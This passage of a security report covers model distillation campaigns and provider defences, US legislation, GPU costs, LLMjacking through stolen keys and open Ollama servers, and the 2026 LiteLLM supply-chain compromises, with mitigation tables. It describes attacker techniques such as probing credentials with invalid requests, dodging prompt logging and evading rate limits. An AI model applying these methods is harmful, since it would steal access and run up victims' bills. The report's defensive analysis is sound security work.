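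Query limits work best against an attacker who needs many queries and has few accounts. The alleged distillation campaigns used thousands of accounts. The one attributed to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A daily cap of 100 per account would have required about 30,000 accounts to sustain that volume, but it would also have stopped an honest programmer whose coding agent sends hundreds of requests. In one case that Anthropic describes, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts over ten days, which is fewer than six per account per day. A cap low enough to stop that would make the service useless to most customers.

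Providers therefore look for accounts that act together. A single request for a careful data analysis looks ordinary, but Anthropic says tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal a campaign. Shared payment methods and synchronised timing are other signs. The American agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use the service as much as they can. OKDiario reports that OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week.

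This kind of detection requires companies to monitor all their customers, and even rare mistakes affect many people. If a provider with 10 million honest customers wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would suspect 10,000 innocent people. In March 2026, Anthropic began checking for signs such as Chinese time zones and proxies without telling users, according to Xataka. Many honest people use a proxy or have a computer set to Chinese time. Anthropic withdrew the checks after a researcher discovered them. Companies can ask suspected customers to prove their identity, but this takes customers' time and requires them to give up some privacy. Neither monitoring nor identity checks stop a firm from buying saved conversations from legitimate accounts.

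A watermark could help a provider prove that a rival copied its model. The provider would give its outputs a faint statistical pattern, such as using certain words slightly more often, and test whether the rival's model showed the same pattern. The watermark would affect every customer's text, though, and a copier could weaken it by rewriting the answers before training on them. A match would also be weak evidence if the rival had trained on public web pages that contained the provider's outputs.

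Providers' terms of use forbid customers from copying a leading model without authorisation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. The terms give the provider grounds to close an account or sue. They are most likely to restrain honest researchers and small firms that want to train a modest model on the leading model's outputs. A firm that uses false names through a foreign reseller is hard to sue and may not care if it loses the account.

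### The law in late 2026

Existing American law is poorly suited to these campaigns, according to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Prosecutors can rarely reach people overseas who break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Under trade-secret law, a company would struggle to prove that particular outputs gave a rival's model particular abilities. Proving the theft of a weights file would be simpler, because the stolen file would match the original.

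The Trump administration promised a crackdown in April 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models*, 2026). Huxiu reports that a White House memorandum has since classed unauthorised foreign distillation as a national security threat. The September advisory from the three agencies only recommends defences. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about suspected campaigns, which no single company could easily see in full.

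The main proposal in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, introduced by Representative Bill Huizenga. The bill would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models and consider sanctions against them, which could include adding them to the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Huxiu reported in July that the House of Representatives had passed the bill. It apparently had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged the government to pass it.

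With sanctions, the government would not have to take a foreign firm to court, but it would still have to decide who had copied what, largely from evidence that the American companies hold, and to separate unauthorised copying from ordinary research. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two representatives introduced on 22 October, would have NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and develop voluntary standards for preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill went to the House science committee and sets no deadline for the standards.

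## Rented, free and stolen computing

Training a copy of a language model takes a lot of computing power, and most other attacks on AI need at least some. An attacker who doesn't own enough hardware can rent it by the hour, use a free service such as Google's Colab, or use somebody else's account without permission.

### What a day of GPUs costs

The cloud company Akamai rents out a server with eight NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPUs for $24 an hour, according to its German price list, *Preisgestaltung für Cloud GPU*. Running all eight for a day uses 192 GPU-hours and costs $576. The server builder eRacks (2026) lists one RTX PRO 6000 at $16,000, so eight would cost $128,000, plus the server and electricity. The two companies may mean different editions of the card, but the price gap is too large for that to change the comparison. Renting would cost more than buying the cards alone only after about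 222 days of continuous use.

Prices for the H100, a GPU common in data centres, are similar. In mid-October 2026, completed rentals averaged $2.74 per GPU-hour on one index, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The same 192 GPU-hours would cost $526 at the average rental price or $678 at the median advertised price.

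The cost of renting an RTX PRO 6000 has risen by about 65% during 2026, and that of the H200, an older-generation NVIDIA GPU, by 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If Akamai's price followed the market, the $576 job would have cost about $350 in January. That increase would hurt a company that trains models all year but would hardly deter an attacker who needs the GPUs for one day.

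Some providers rent by the year rather than by the day. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* quotes 43,000 yuan a month for a server with eight of NVIDIA's H20 chips, on a one-year contract. A new server of this type was on sale for 2.4 million yuan, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium*. The monthly rent is less than 2% of the purchase price, but the customer must commit to 516,000 yuan for the year.

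MITRE's ATLAS entry *AI Development Workspaces* notes that attackers can also divide a job among several rented accounts to avoid detection. This works well for altering a thousand pictures, because each can be altered separately. Training one large model is harder to divide, because the processors have to exchange results constantly over very fast connections.

### Which attacks need rented machines

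A rough calculation shows how much the need for computing varies. Suppose an image filter takes 4 billion calculations to score a picture, and finding the gradient takes another 8 billion. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text, by a common rule of thumb. Suppose also that a laptop does 100 billion calculations a second, while a rented GPU does 100 trillion and costs $3 an hour.

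| Job | Time on the laptop | Rented GPU time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter one picture in 100 small steps | 12 seconds | About a hundredth of a second | Under one cent |
| Train a surrogate filter on a million pictures, 50 times over | 69 days | 1.7 hours | $5 |
| Train a language model with 300 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of another model's answers | 5,700 years | 50,000 hours | $150,000 |

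Attackers have never needed much computing power to fool a small image classifier. Anyone with the model's weights could do it on an ordinary laptop, and Lohn used a free GPU for the Healy Hall photograph. An attacker who has to train a surrogate model can save weeks by renting computing power. But a gaming computer with its own GPU would also be much faster than a laptop, and an attacker who downloads a finished model such as Bumble's doesn't need to train one.

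Renting makes the most difference for large language models. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 300 billion parameters takes up 600 gigabytes, far more than a laptop can hold in memory. The eight cards in Akamai's largest server have 768 gigabytes in total, so a customer could run the model there for $24 an hour. Training a model takes several times as much memory as running it. One Chinese company wanted 128 H200 GPUs to train a model of this size, according to Shanghai Metals Market. With 128 of the GPUs in the example, the training run in the table would take about 16 days.

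The $150,000 pays for one successful run on a model that somebody else has already trained on ordinary text. An attacker may be able to download such a model, but still has to pay for failed runs and for the 10 billion tokens of answers. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, the answers alone would cost $100,000. A company could afford this, but few individuals could.

Producing text with a smaller open-weight model is much cheaper. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* puts the cost at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens on rented GPUs in constant use. At that rate, ten thousand scam messages of 300 tokens each would cost about a dollar at most. The cost of computing is therefore a barrier mainly for people who want to copy a leading model, or to run one on the scale of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident.

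### The trail a customer leaves

An attacker who rents a GPU usually leaves a record with the cloud company, unlike one who works on a home computer. Akamai requires a valid credit card on the account, and customers must request access to its RTX PRO 6000 servers before using them. A provider can also record when and from where a customer signed in, close the account, and give its records to the police.

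Renting can therefore lower an attacker's computing cost but raise the risk of identification. Suppose that being caught would cost the attacker $100,000, and that using a rented account raises the chance of being caught by one percentage point. That adds $1,000 to the attacker's expected cost, more than the $576 bill for a day of GPUs. An attacker who only wants to alter a few pictures is better off using the laptop, which is free and safer.

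The records help only if someone connects them with an attack. Training a surrogate filter looks much like training an ordinary filter, and the provider may not inspect what its customers compute. There seems to be no published case of a provider closing a customer's account for preparing adversarial examples on rented GPUs, either because few attackers do this or because providers rarely notice.

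### LLMjacking and its first cases

An attacker who uses someone else's account avoids the bill, and the payment records identify the victim. LLMjacking means using stolen credentials or unprotected servers to run language models at someone else's expense. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, says the name comes from its resemblance to crimes such as cryptojacking, in which intruders use hijacked servers to mine cryptocurrency.

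Cryptojacking drains a victim's resources slowly, while LLMjacking can produce a huge cloud bill within hours. Cryptojacking gives the thief coins to spend or exchange, but stolen access to a language model is valuable only to people who want its answers, so the thief has to use it or find customers.

In an early case that Sysdig reported in 2024, intruders took cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a web framework. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. It didn't run real prompts at this stage. In one test, it sent a deliberately invalid request, because the error message showed whether the credentials could reach a model.

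The intruders also checked whether the victim's account was logging prompts and answers. They appeared to use an open-source reverse proxy, a program that passes customers' requests through a pool of accounts without showing the customers the keys. Its developers say it won't use Amazon keys from accounts with this logging turned on. Without the logs, victims would see that someone had used the model, but not what for.

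Sysdig estimated that such an attack could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. At the time, Amazon let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens a minute with Anthropic's Claude 2 in each region, at an average of $0.016 per thousand tokens:

500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080 a day

This was a worst case based on prices and quotas, not an actual bill. Later in 2024, attackers began using stolen credentials to enable models that the victim hadn't turned on. CyberInsider reported more than 85,000 requests on 11 July, and possible costs of over $100,000 a day with the more expensive Claude 3 Opus. Sysdig (2024) used the same daily figure in its annual threat review.

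### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Using a stolen account doesn't guarantee anonymity. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI accounts and altered what the services would produce. The group then sold access, with instructions, to people who made sexual images of celebrities without their consent.

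Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. In 2025 it named four of them, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal cases. The court allowed the company to seize a website that the group relied on.

Suspected members then began blaming one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers. Users of a discussion board claimed that one man had left his real name on sites where programmers share code. Microsoft doesn't explain how much its own account records helped, so the case is only partial evidence that cloud accounts can be traced. It does show that a large company can find some of the people behind stolen access, although this took a lawsuit and months of investigation. Microsoft wrote that its action strongly deterred the group's members,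 but by 2026 other groups were selling stolen access on a larger scale.

### The resale market in 2026

Researchers at Pillar Security set up decoy servers to attract attackers. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day according to Techzine. The attackers looked for exposed AI servers, checked which ones worked and sold access to them. Besides language models, they targeted servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools and data. Decoys record attempts, so the 35,000 sessions don't show how many real servers the attackers got into.

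Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which draws on investigations by its security subsidiary Mandiant, provides better evidence of losses. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a day. Some bills reached $1 million before the attackers lost access. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

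The criminals have begun to specialise. Some break into companies, while others run what Google calls "LLM Mixers", services that collect and resell stolen access. One of these, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250, according to Help Net Security. Google infers from the price difference that Jet Night can only make a profit with stolen keys.

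One of Jet Night's suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The calls averaged at least 17 a second and cost a little under $2 each. The seller earned much less than the victim lost, unless it had a great many customers, because bringing in $1 million would take more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions at $60 each.

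TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* claims that costs can reach six figures in six minutes. None of the incidents it describes supports this. At the rate of the Jet Night case, about $125,000 an hour, a bill would take roughly 48 minutes to reach $100,000.

Most of the thieves got in with stolen cloud credentials. Some collected keys that developers had left in public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. A group that Google calls UNC6993 ran a fake sign-up page where visitors pasted in data containing an active access token. The token let the group get around passwords and multi-factor authentication. Others exploited flaws in software such as LiteLLM, which routes requests to models.

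One attacker got around the provider's rate limits by repeatedly creating and deleting accounts inside the victim's cloud, according to TechRadar, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much the usage cost. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were off until the attackers switched them on, so a company can be a victim of LLMjacking even if it doesn't use AI.

Victims detect some of these thefts. Jet Night has announced several outages to its customers, probably because companies discovered the thefts and cancelled the keys. But cancelling a key stops only that theft, and Jet Night can look for another supplier.

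### Servers without a password

Attackers don't need stolen credentials to use a server that its owner has left open. Ollama is an open-source program for running language models on one's own computer. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. A little over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

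The total overstates how many servers an attacker could use at any one time, because it covers 293 days of scanning. More than a third of the servers appeared only once. Home internet addresses often change, so the scans may have counted some computers more than once. The roughly 23,000 servers that appeared more than 100 times are a better guide to what attackers can rely on, and they accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

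By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Owners who want to use it from another device can change one setting, which may open it to the whole internet. Ollama doesn't require them to set a password when they do this, so the model can end up available to anyone who finds its address.

The exposed models are mostly much smaller than the ones Jet Night advertises. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the models were compressed to run on modest hardware. They would be little use to someone who wants a leading model's abilities, but they can write spam and phishing messages in bulk. The server's owner pays for the electricity, and no provider monitors the requests. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 servers with standard instructions that removed the model's safety limits.

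SentinelLABS considers access to tools the most serious risk. More than 48% of the servers advertised that their models could call tools, which may let the models run code or reach other software. A stranger could ask such a model to list configuration files or look for passwords in a company's code, without breaking into anything else. An attacker may also be able to send traffic through a server in someone's home. Websites are more likely to trust that traffic because it seems to come from a household.

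The owners of exposed servers can be hard to warn. A cloud company can shut down a customer's server, but nobody has the same control over a computer in a private home. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method. The study measured exposure and didn't count how many servers criminals had used, but Pillar's decoys show that people are searching for servers like these.

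### Protecting keys and servers

*LLMjacking* (David, 2026) advises companies to treat the keys to AI services like credit cards. Authentication, short-lived keys, spending limits and usage alerts all help, listed roughly from most to least useful, because the earlier ones can prevent a theft and the later ones mostly reduce the loss.

Authentication means that a server checks who sent a request before answering it. It would keep strangers out of the exposed Ollama servers, and owners who don't need remote access can get the same result by keeping the default setting. It doesn't help if a thief has a valid key or an active session token, as UNC6993 did.

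Keys that expire quickly make many thefts useless. A key that lasts an hour will probably have stopped working by the time a stranger finds it in public code. But a thief who gets it immediately and spends as fast as Jet Night's supplier could still run up $125,000 in charges before it expires. An intruder who can create new keys can keep using the account after the old ones expire. Sysdig therefore recommends giving each account only the permissions it needs.

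An enforced spending limit of $5,000 a day would have stopped Jet Night's supplier within three minutes. For a company whose key has already been stolen, such a limit may save more money than an early expiry date. But when spending reaches the limit, the company's own applications stop working too. Attackers who control the whole cloud account may also be able to raise the limit, just as some switched on AI services.

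Alerts help only if someone reacts in time. At the same rate of spending, a half-hour delay would cost about $62,500. An alert about a change in the account can come earlier than one about a large bill. Mandiant advises companies to watch for changes to their AI accounts and services. Sysdig suggests looking for the failed requests that thieves use to test credentials, which can reveal a theft before the expensive use begins.

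## Open-source software inside AI systems

A company that never leaves its keys in public code can still lose them by installing a program that someone has tampered with, or one with a flaw its developers overlooked. It relies on the security of open-source projects it may never have looked at.

### Dependencies and release pipelines

A dependency is software that another program needs in order to run. Bumble's image filter depends on TensorFlow, which needs NumPy, a library for arithmetic on large tables of numbers. NumPy is therefore an indirect dependency of the filter, and a developer who chooses TensorFlow may never think about NumPy.

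A release pipeline automatically builds a project's source code into a package, tests it and uploads it to a registry such as PyPI. The upload requires credentials, and anyone who steals them or takes control of the pipeline can publish software under the project's name.

Faults in a dependency can be accidental or deliberate. An accidental flaw is a developer's mistake, such as a missing password check. It does no harm until an attacker discovers it and finds a system that has it. Updating the package removes the flaw. A deliberate fault is code that an attacker planted, and it starts working as soon as the victim installs or runs the package. A later update doesn't recover anything the code has stolen, so the victim also has to replace every password and key it could have read.

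### Why attackers want a gateway

Attackers planted code in LiteLLM twice in 2026. LiteLLM is a free gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the language models they use. It converts requests for more than 100 models into one format, according to Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* (2026). A company can then switch providers without rewriting its applications and see in one place who is spending how much.

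To do this, the gateway has to hold the company's keys. A key stolen from one programmer may open one account at one provider, while a gateway's database can hold keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) calls such gateways "uniquely high-value targets" for this reason.

Wiz, a cloud-security company, found LiteLLM in 36% of cloud environments. Many users never chose it, because popular tools for building AI agents, including CrewAI and DSPy, depend on it, according to Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval* reports that about 33,000 LiteLLM servers were reachable from the internet in March.

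### March 2026: a stolen publishing token

The March attack started in Trivy, a free security tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. On 19 March a criminal group known as TeamPCP released a harmful version, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026). LiteLLM ran Trivy in its release pipeline without specifying which version to use, and the company believes the pipeline used a compromised one.

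According to *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), this gave the attackers so much because every step of the pipeline shared one environment, which put the scanner alongside the credentials for publishing releases. Those credentials were fixed values that stayed valid for a long time, and they covered both PyPI and the registries for container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of a program and everything it needs.

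On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used a stolen token to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and they uploaded version 1.82.8 soon afterwards. Both versions collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The code in 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that did not use LiteLLM.

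A bug in the attackers' code gave them away by starting new processes until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Openwall (2026) credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with reporting the attack. He hadn't installed LiteLLM himself, but his code editor had pulled it in through a plugin, according to HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Someone using the project owner's account closed the public discussion of the problem, and hundreds of bots filled it with spam, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026).

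LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the compromised packages were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* says they were online for at least two hours. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems.

The attackers stole a large amount of data even though the exposure was short. In August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*. A company's name in the archive doesn't prove that anyone used its credentials. Australian police have since charged two men whom they accuse of belonging to TeamPCP.

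Trend Micro's technical analysis found that the campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure, and that LiteLLM was one of several projects affected as the attackers moved from one developer tool to the next. The October attackers, by contrast, wanted "upstream inference API tokens", which give access to the models, according to LiteLLM's own analysis, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*.

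### October 2026: a key nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release pipeline. It moved releases to a private repository, signed its container images, and let only an account tied to one laptop in its office approve publication, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. The second attack went through this new pipeline. The times below come from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens and Hijack Release* (2026).

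| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 May | LiteLLM accidentally publishes the master key to an internal system that runs AI agents. Staff remove the file but don't revoke the key. |
| 10 October | An attacker uses the key to enter that system and takes a GitHub token with the organisation owner's full rights, then obtains the tokens of two engineers. |
| 21 October, 10:08–11:08 | The attacker switches off protections and points the pipeline at a copy of the source code under a nearly identical name. |
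| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI. |
| 11:46 | Harmful container images follow. |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack. |
| 13:23 | PyPI blocks the package. |
| 14:20 | The last harmful container labels are gone or point to clean images. |

The laptop rule might have stopped the release, but LiteLLM had relaxed it earlier that week to publish fixes more often. The change let any two engineers start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

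LiteLLM's first account of the break-in was partly wrong. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that the intruder had exploited a recently patched flaw in one of its internal servers and found the GitHub tokens in that server's logs. Two days later, it traced the attack to the key from May instead. LiteLLM (2026) calls the later report definitive and has left the earlier one online as a record of the investigation.

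Wiz used public download data to count about 49,000 downloads of the harmful version, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The number of victims may be lower, since one company's automated systems may download the same package many times. Another security company, Socket, estimated that LiteLLM is usually downloaded about 23 million times a week. At that rate, users would have downloaded about 237,000 copies of all versions during the 104 minutes the harmful one was available, so roughly four in five of those downloads were probably of other versions.

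Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that within about four and a half hours, the thieves were testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the accounts could access, a sign of LLMjacking. In a few cases they also listed the users and access keys in the victim's account. No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

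### Flaws left by accident

LiteLLM has also had ordinary security flaws. The security company Check Point found that any user of the gateway, even one with read-only rights, could take administrative control of it. Another flaw let any user make the gateway send its provider keys to an outside server. Version 1.83.9 fixes both, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026) counts at least six catalogued flaws in LiteLLM during the year, two of which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as exploited.

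Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work over many machines, accepted jobs without a password by default. Anyscale, the company behind it, considered this a design choice because it intended Ray to run only inside a trusted network. The public catalogue of flaws therefore listed the problem as "disputed", and some security scanners didn't report it.

Many owners connected Ray to the internet anyway. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had spent seven months breaking into exposed Ray servers, a campaign it called ShadowRay. They used the machines to mine cryptocurrency and could read passwords, customer data and keys for AI services. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which hijacked Ray servers searched for others to infect. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, though attackers had not necessarily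 entered them all. Owners can protect themselves by keeping Ray behind a firewall and turning on the password-like token check that Anyscale has since added.

Also in November 2025, Oligo showed how one mistake had spread through serving engines, the software that runs language models for users. The affected engines accepted messages from other machines without checking who sent them, and processed them in a way that let the sender run commands. An attacker who could reach the connection that received these messages could take over the server and copy the model's weights. Oligo first found the mistake in Meta's Llama software, and then in engines from NVIDIA, Microsoft and Modular and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. Some developers had copied the code from one another, and one file in SGLang was labelled as coming from vLLM.

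The fix was to use a message format that can't carry commands and to keep these connections off public networks, but each project had to make these changes itself. Meta fixed its software in October 2024, and more than a year later Oligo still found engines that were only partly fixed or not fixed at all.

NVIDIA's Container Toolkit lets containers, which are running copies of container images, use a machine's GPUs. Cloud companies often run different customers' containers on the same machine and rely on software to keep them apart. In September 2024, Wiz reported a flaw in the toolkit that could let a malicious container bypass this separation and take control of the whole machine. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete. In July 2025, Wiz reported another such flaw and estimated that 37% of cloud environments had a vulnerable version of the toolkit.

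An attacker can become a customer on a shared server, upload a harmful container, and use it to read other customers' data and models. On a company's own server, the attacker would first have to get someone there to run the container. Updating the toolkit removes the known flaws. Cloud companies can also give each customer a separate virtual machine, which is a stronger barrier than a container but uses more resources.

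### One component in many systems

A monoculture exists when many systems rely on the same component, so that one fault can affect them all. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same gateway, and attackers have a 10% chance of planting code in it each year. On average, 100 companies a year are affected, but in most years none are, and in about one year in ten all 1,000 are. If the companies are instead split equally among ten gateways, each with the same 10% risk, the average is still 100. At least one gateway is hit in about two years out of three, but all ten are almost never hit in the same year.

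A gateway with 1,000 customers is a better target than any of ten gateways with 100 customers each, which favours diversity. But the larger gateway has more users to report problems and perhaps more money for security, while the ten smaller projects might each have a single maintainer who never tests for flaws.

The cases support both sides of this comparison. LiteLLM's popularity let one harmful release reach a very large number of machines in under two hours, and Trivy's popularity had given the March attackers a way into LiteLLM's pipeline. But popularity also spread the repair. Once PyPI blocked the October package, nobody could install it from PyPI. The container images needed a separate repair, which took almost another hour.

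The serving engines' developers copied code instead of sharing a library. This spread the flaw as widely as a shared library would have, but Meta's fix did not reach any of the copies. When attackers plant malicious code, even a fix to a shared library only stops new infections, and each victim still has to replace its own stolen keys.

A project can reduce its exposure to supply-chain attacks by using fewer outside packages. In May 2026, attackers planted malicious code in Mistral's official Python package and more than 170 others. LiteLLM was not affected because it sends requests to Mistral directly and doesn't use that package.

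### The "many eyes" argument

Supporters of open source often argue that public code is safer because so many people can inspect it. Eric Raymond, a programmer and writer, wrote in the 1990s that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Outsiders can find a flaw, prove it exists and suggest a fix without the owner's permission, while users of closed software have to trust the company that sells it.

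One objection is that few people read the code unless they are paid to. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years although much of the internet depended on the library. LiteLLM found several flaws in its code after hiring auditors and offering rewards for reporting them. Public access made this inspection easier, but the code had been public for years before it began.

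The argument also assumes that people inspect the same software they install. Anyone who read LiteLLM's source code on GitHub in March would have found nothing wrong. The same was true in October, when the security company GMO Flatt found three files in the PyPI package that were not in the source code, according to ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). The public source code did help investigators, because they could compare the package with it. A tool could make that comparison automatically for every release.

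Detection times give some support to openness, at least for planted code:

| Compromised software | Source code | Time until someone noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Open | Under an hour, by LiteLLM's account | The harmful code crashed a user's machine |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Open | 27 minutes | A security researcher reported it |
| XZ Utils, a compression tool, 2024 | Open | About five weeks | A programmer wondered why logins were slow |
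| CCleaner, a clean-up program, 2017 | Closed | About four weeks | A security company noticed suspicious behaviour |
| SolarWinds Orion, network software, 2020 | Closed | More than eight months | The security firm FireEye investigated its own break-in |

In the SolarWinds case, as in the LiteLLM case in October, intruders got the company's own build process to produce harmful software and sign it as genuine. Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers had the harmful update, and none of them could compare it with the source code.

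But the attackers also behaved differently. The SolarWinds intruders were spies who made their code wait about two weeks before doing anything, while the LiteLLM thieves immediately stole whatever they could. A patient attacker can hide in open software too, as one did in XZ Utils for longer than CCleaner's attackers hid in a closed program. The table also leaves out any attack that nobody has discovered.

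Public code also helps attackers exploit accidental flaws. LiteLLM (2026) warned that attackers can now use an AI agent to quickly work out a flaw from its published repair, before users have updated. It therefore plans to distribute repairs for the most severe flaws privately before publishing them. Organisations with early access would be safer, but users of the public version would unknowingly stay vulnerable during the delay, and fewer outsiders could check the repair.

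### Which protections would have worked

Pinning a dependency means telling the installer to fetch one exact version instead of the newest. Adding a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, makes this stricter because the installer rejects the file if the fingerprint has changed. In the Trivy attack, TeamPCP redirected 75 of the 76 version labels for one Trivy component to harmful code, according to BoostSecurity, so even users who had pinned a label could get that code. A hash would have exposed the change, provided the original file was clean.

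Trusted publishing protects uploads to PyPI by removing the need for a permanent token, which an attacker could steal. PyPI instead accepts packages from a named release pipeline, which gets a new, short-lived credential for each release. About 45,000 projects had adopted trusted publishing by November 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool*.

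| Protection | Would it have stopped the March attack? | Would it have stopped the October attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Users pin an earlier version by hash | Yes, for those users | Yes, for those users |
| LiteLLM pins its scanner by hash | Yes | No, the attacker didn't use the scanner |
| Trusted publishing | Probably, with separated build systems | No, it was already in place |
| Separated build systems | Yes, the scanner couldn't have read the publishing token | Not alone, because the attacker had the owner's rights |
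| Complete key revocation | Perhaps, if done after news of the Trivy attack | Yes, the attacker's known way in would have closed |
| A three-day wait before installing new versions | Yes, for users who waited | Yes, for users who waited |

Trusted publishing needs separated build systems because a harmful scanner in the same environment as the release step might steal or misuse even a short-lived credential. LiteLLM introduced both after March. These measures protected the pipeline from outsiders, but the attacker in October used the access rights of the people who ran it.

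Signatures failed for the same reason. LiteLLM said its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the harmful version, so a user who checked the signature would have seen nothing wrong. Checking where the code came from could have worked better, because the build records named the lookalike repository, whose name differed from the real one's by a hyphen. Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed releases without a permanently stored key. This removes one secret that an intruder could steal, but someone who controls the pipeline may still be able to get a signature.

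Revoking the leaked key would have taken LiteLLM very little effort. The staff had noticed the leak and listed the key for revocation, but it stayed valid for another 136 days. Deleting the file couldn't help once somebody had a copy. Narrower permissions would also have limited the damage, and a system that only proposes code changes doesn't need the owner's full rights.

A waiting period relies on others to discover the problem first. GMO Flatt says its service, which holds back new PyPI packages for three days, kept all its customers safe in October. The company is describing its own product, but the claim is plausible because PyPI blocked both attacks within hours. But if everyone waited three days, crashes like McMahon's would no longer provide early warning, and automated scanners would have to find the harmful code alone.

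### The container images

LiteLLM said that its official container images were not affected in the March attack because they pin their dependencies and do not rely on the compromised PyPI packages. Pinning was probably the less important reason, because fixing the versions of other packages cannot protect an image if the attacker has changed LiteLLM itself. The images were safe mainly because the attackers had altered only the packages on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff wrote that the credentials for publishing container images were exposed in the same environment, so the attackers may have been able to replace the images too.

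In October the attacker controlled the pipeline that built the images, so pinning what went inside them gave LiteLLM no protection. Labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" are supposed to move to each new release, and they moved to the harmful one. LiteLLM had made its version labels permanent after March, which stops anyone from changing an old release but not from publishing a harmful new one. Customers who had pinned an earlier image by its digest (a hash of the image) were protected, as were enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry.

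Pinning can also leave users without later security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised its users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. Version 1.82.6 contained no planted code, but it did have an accidental flaw in the part of the gateway that checks users' keys. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.7, but anyone who had pinned the old version and forgotten to update remained vulnerable.

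## Public model files and datasets

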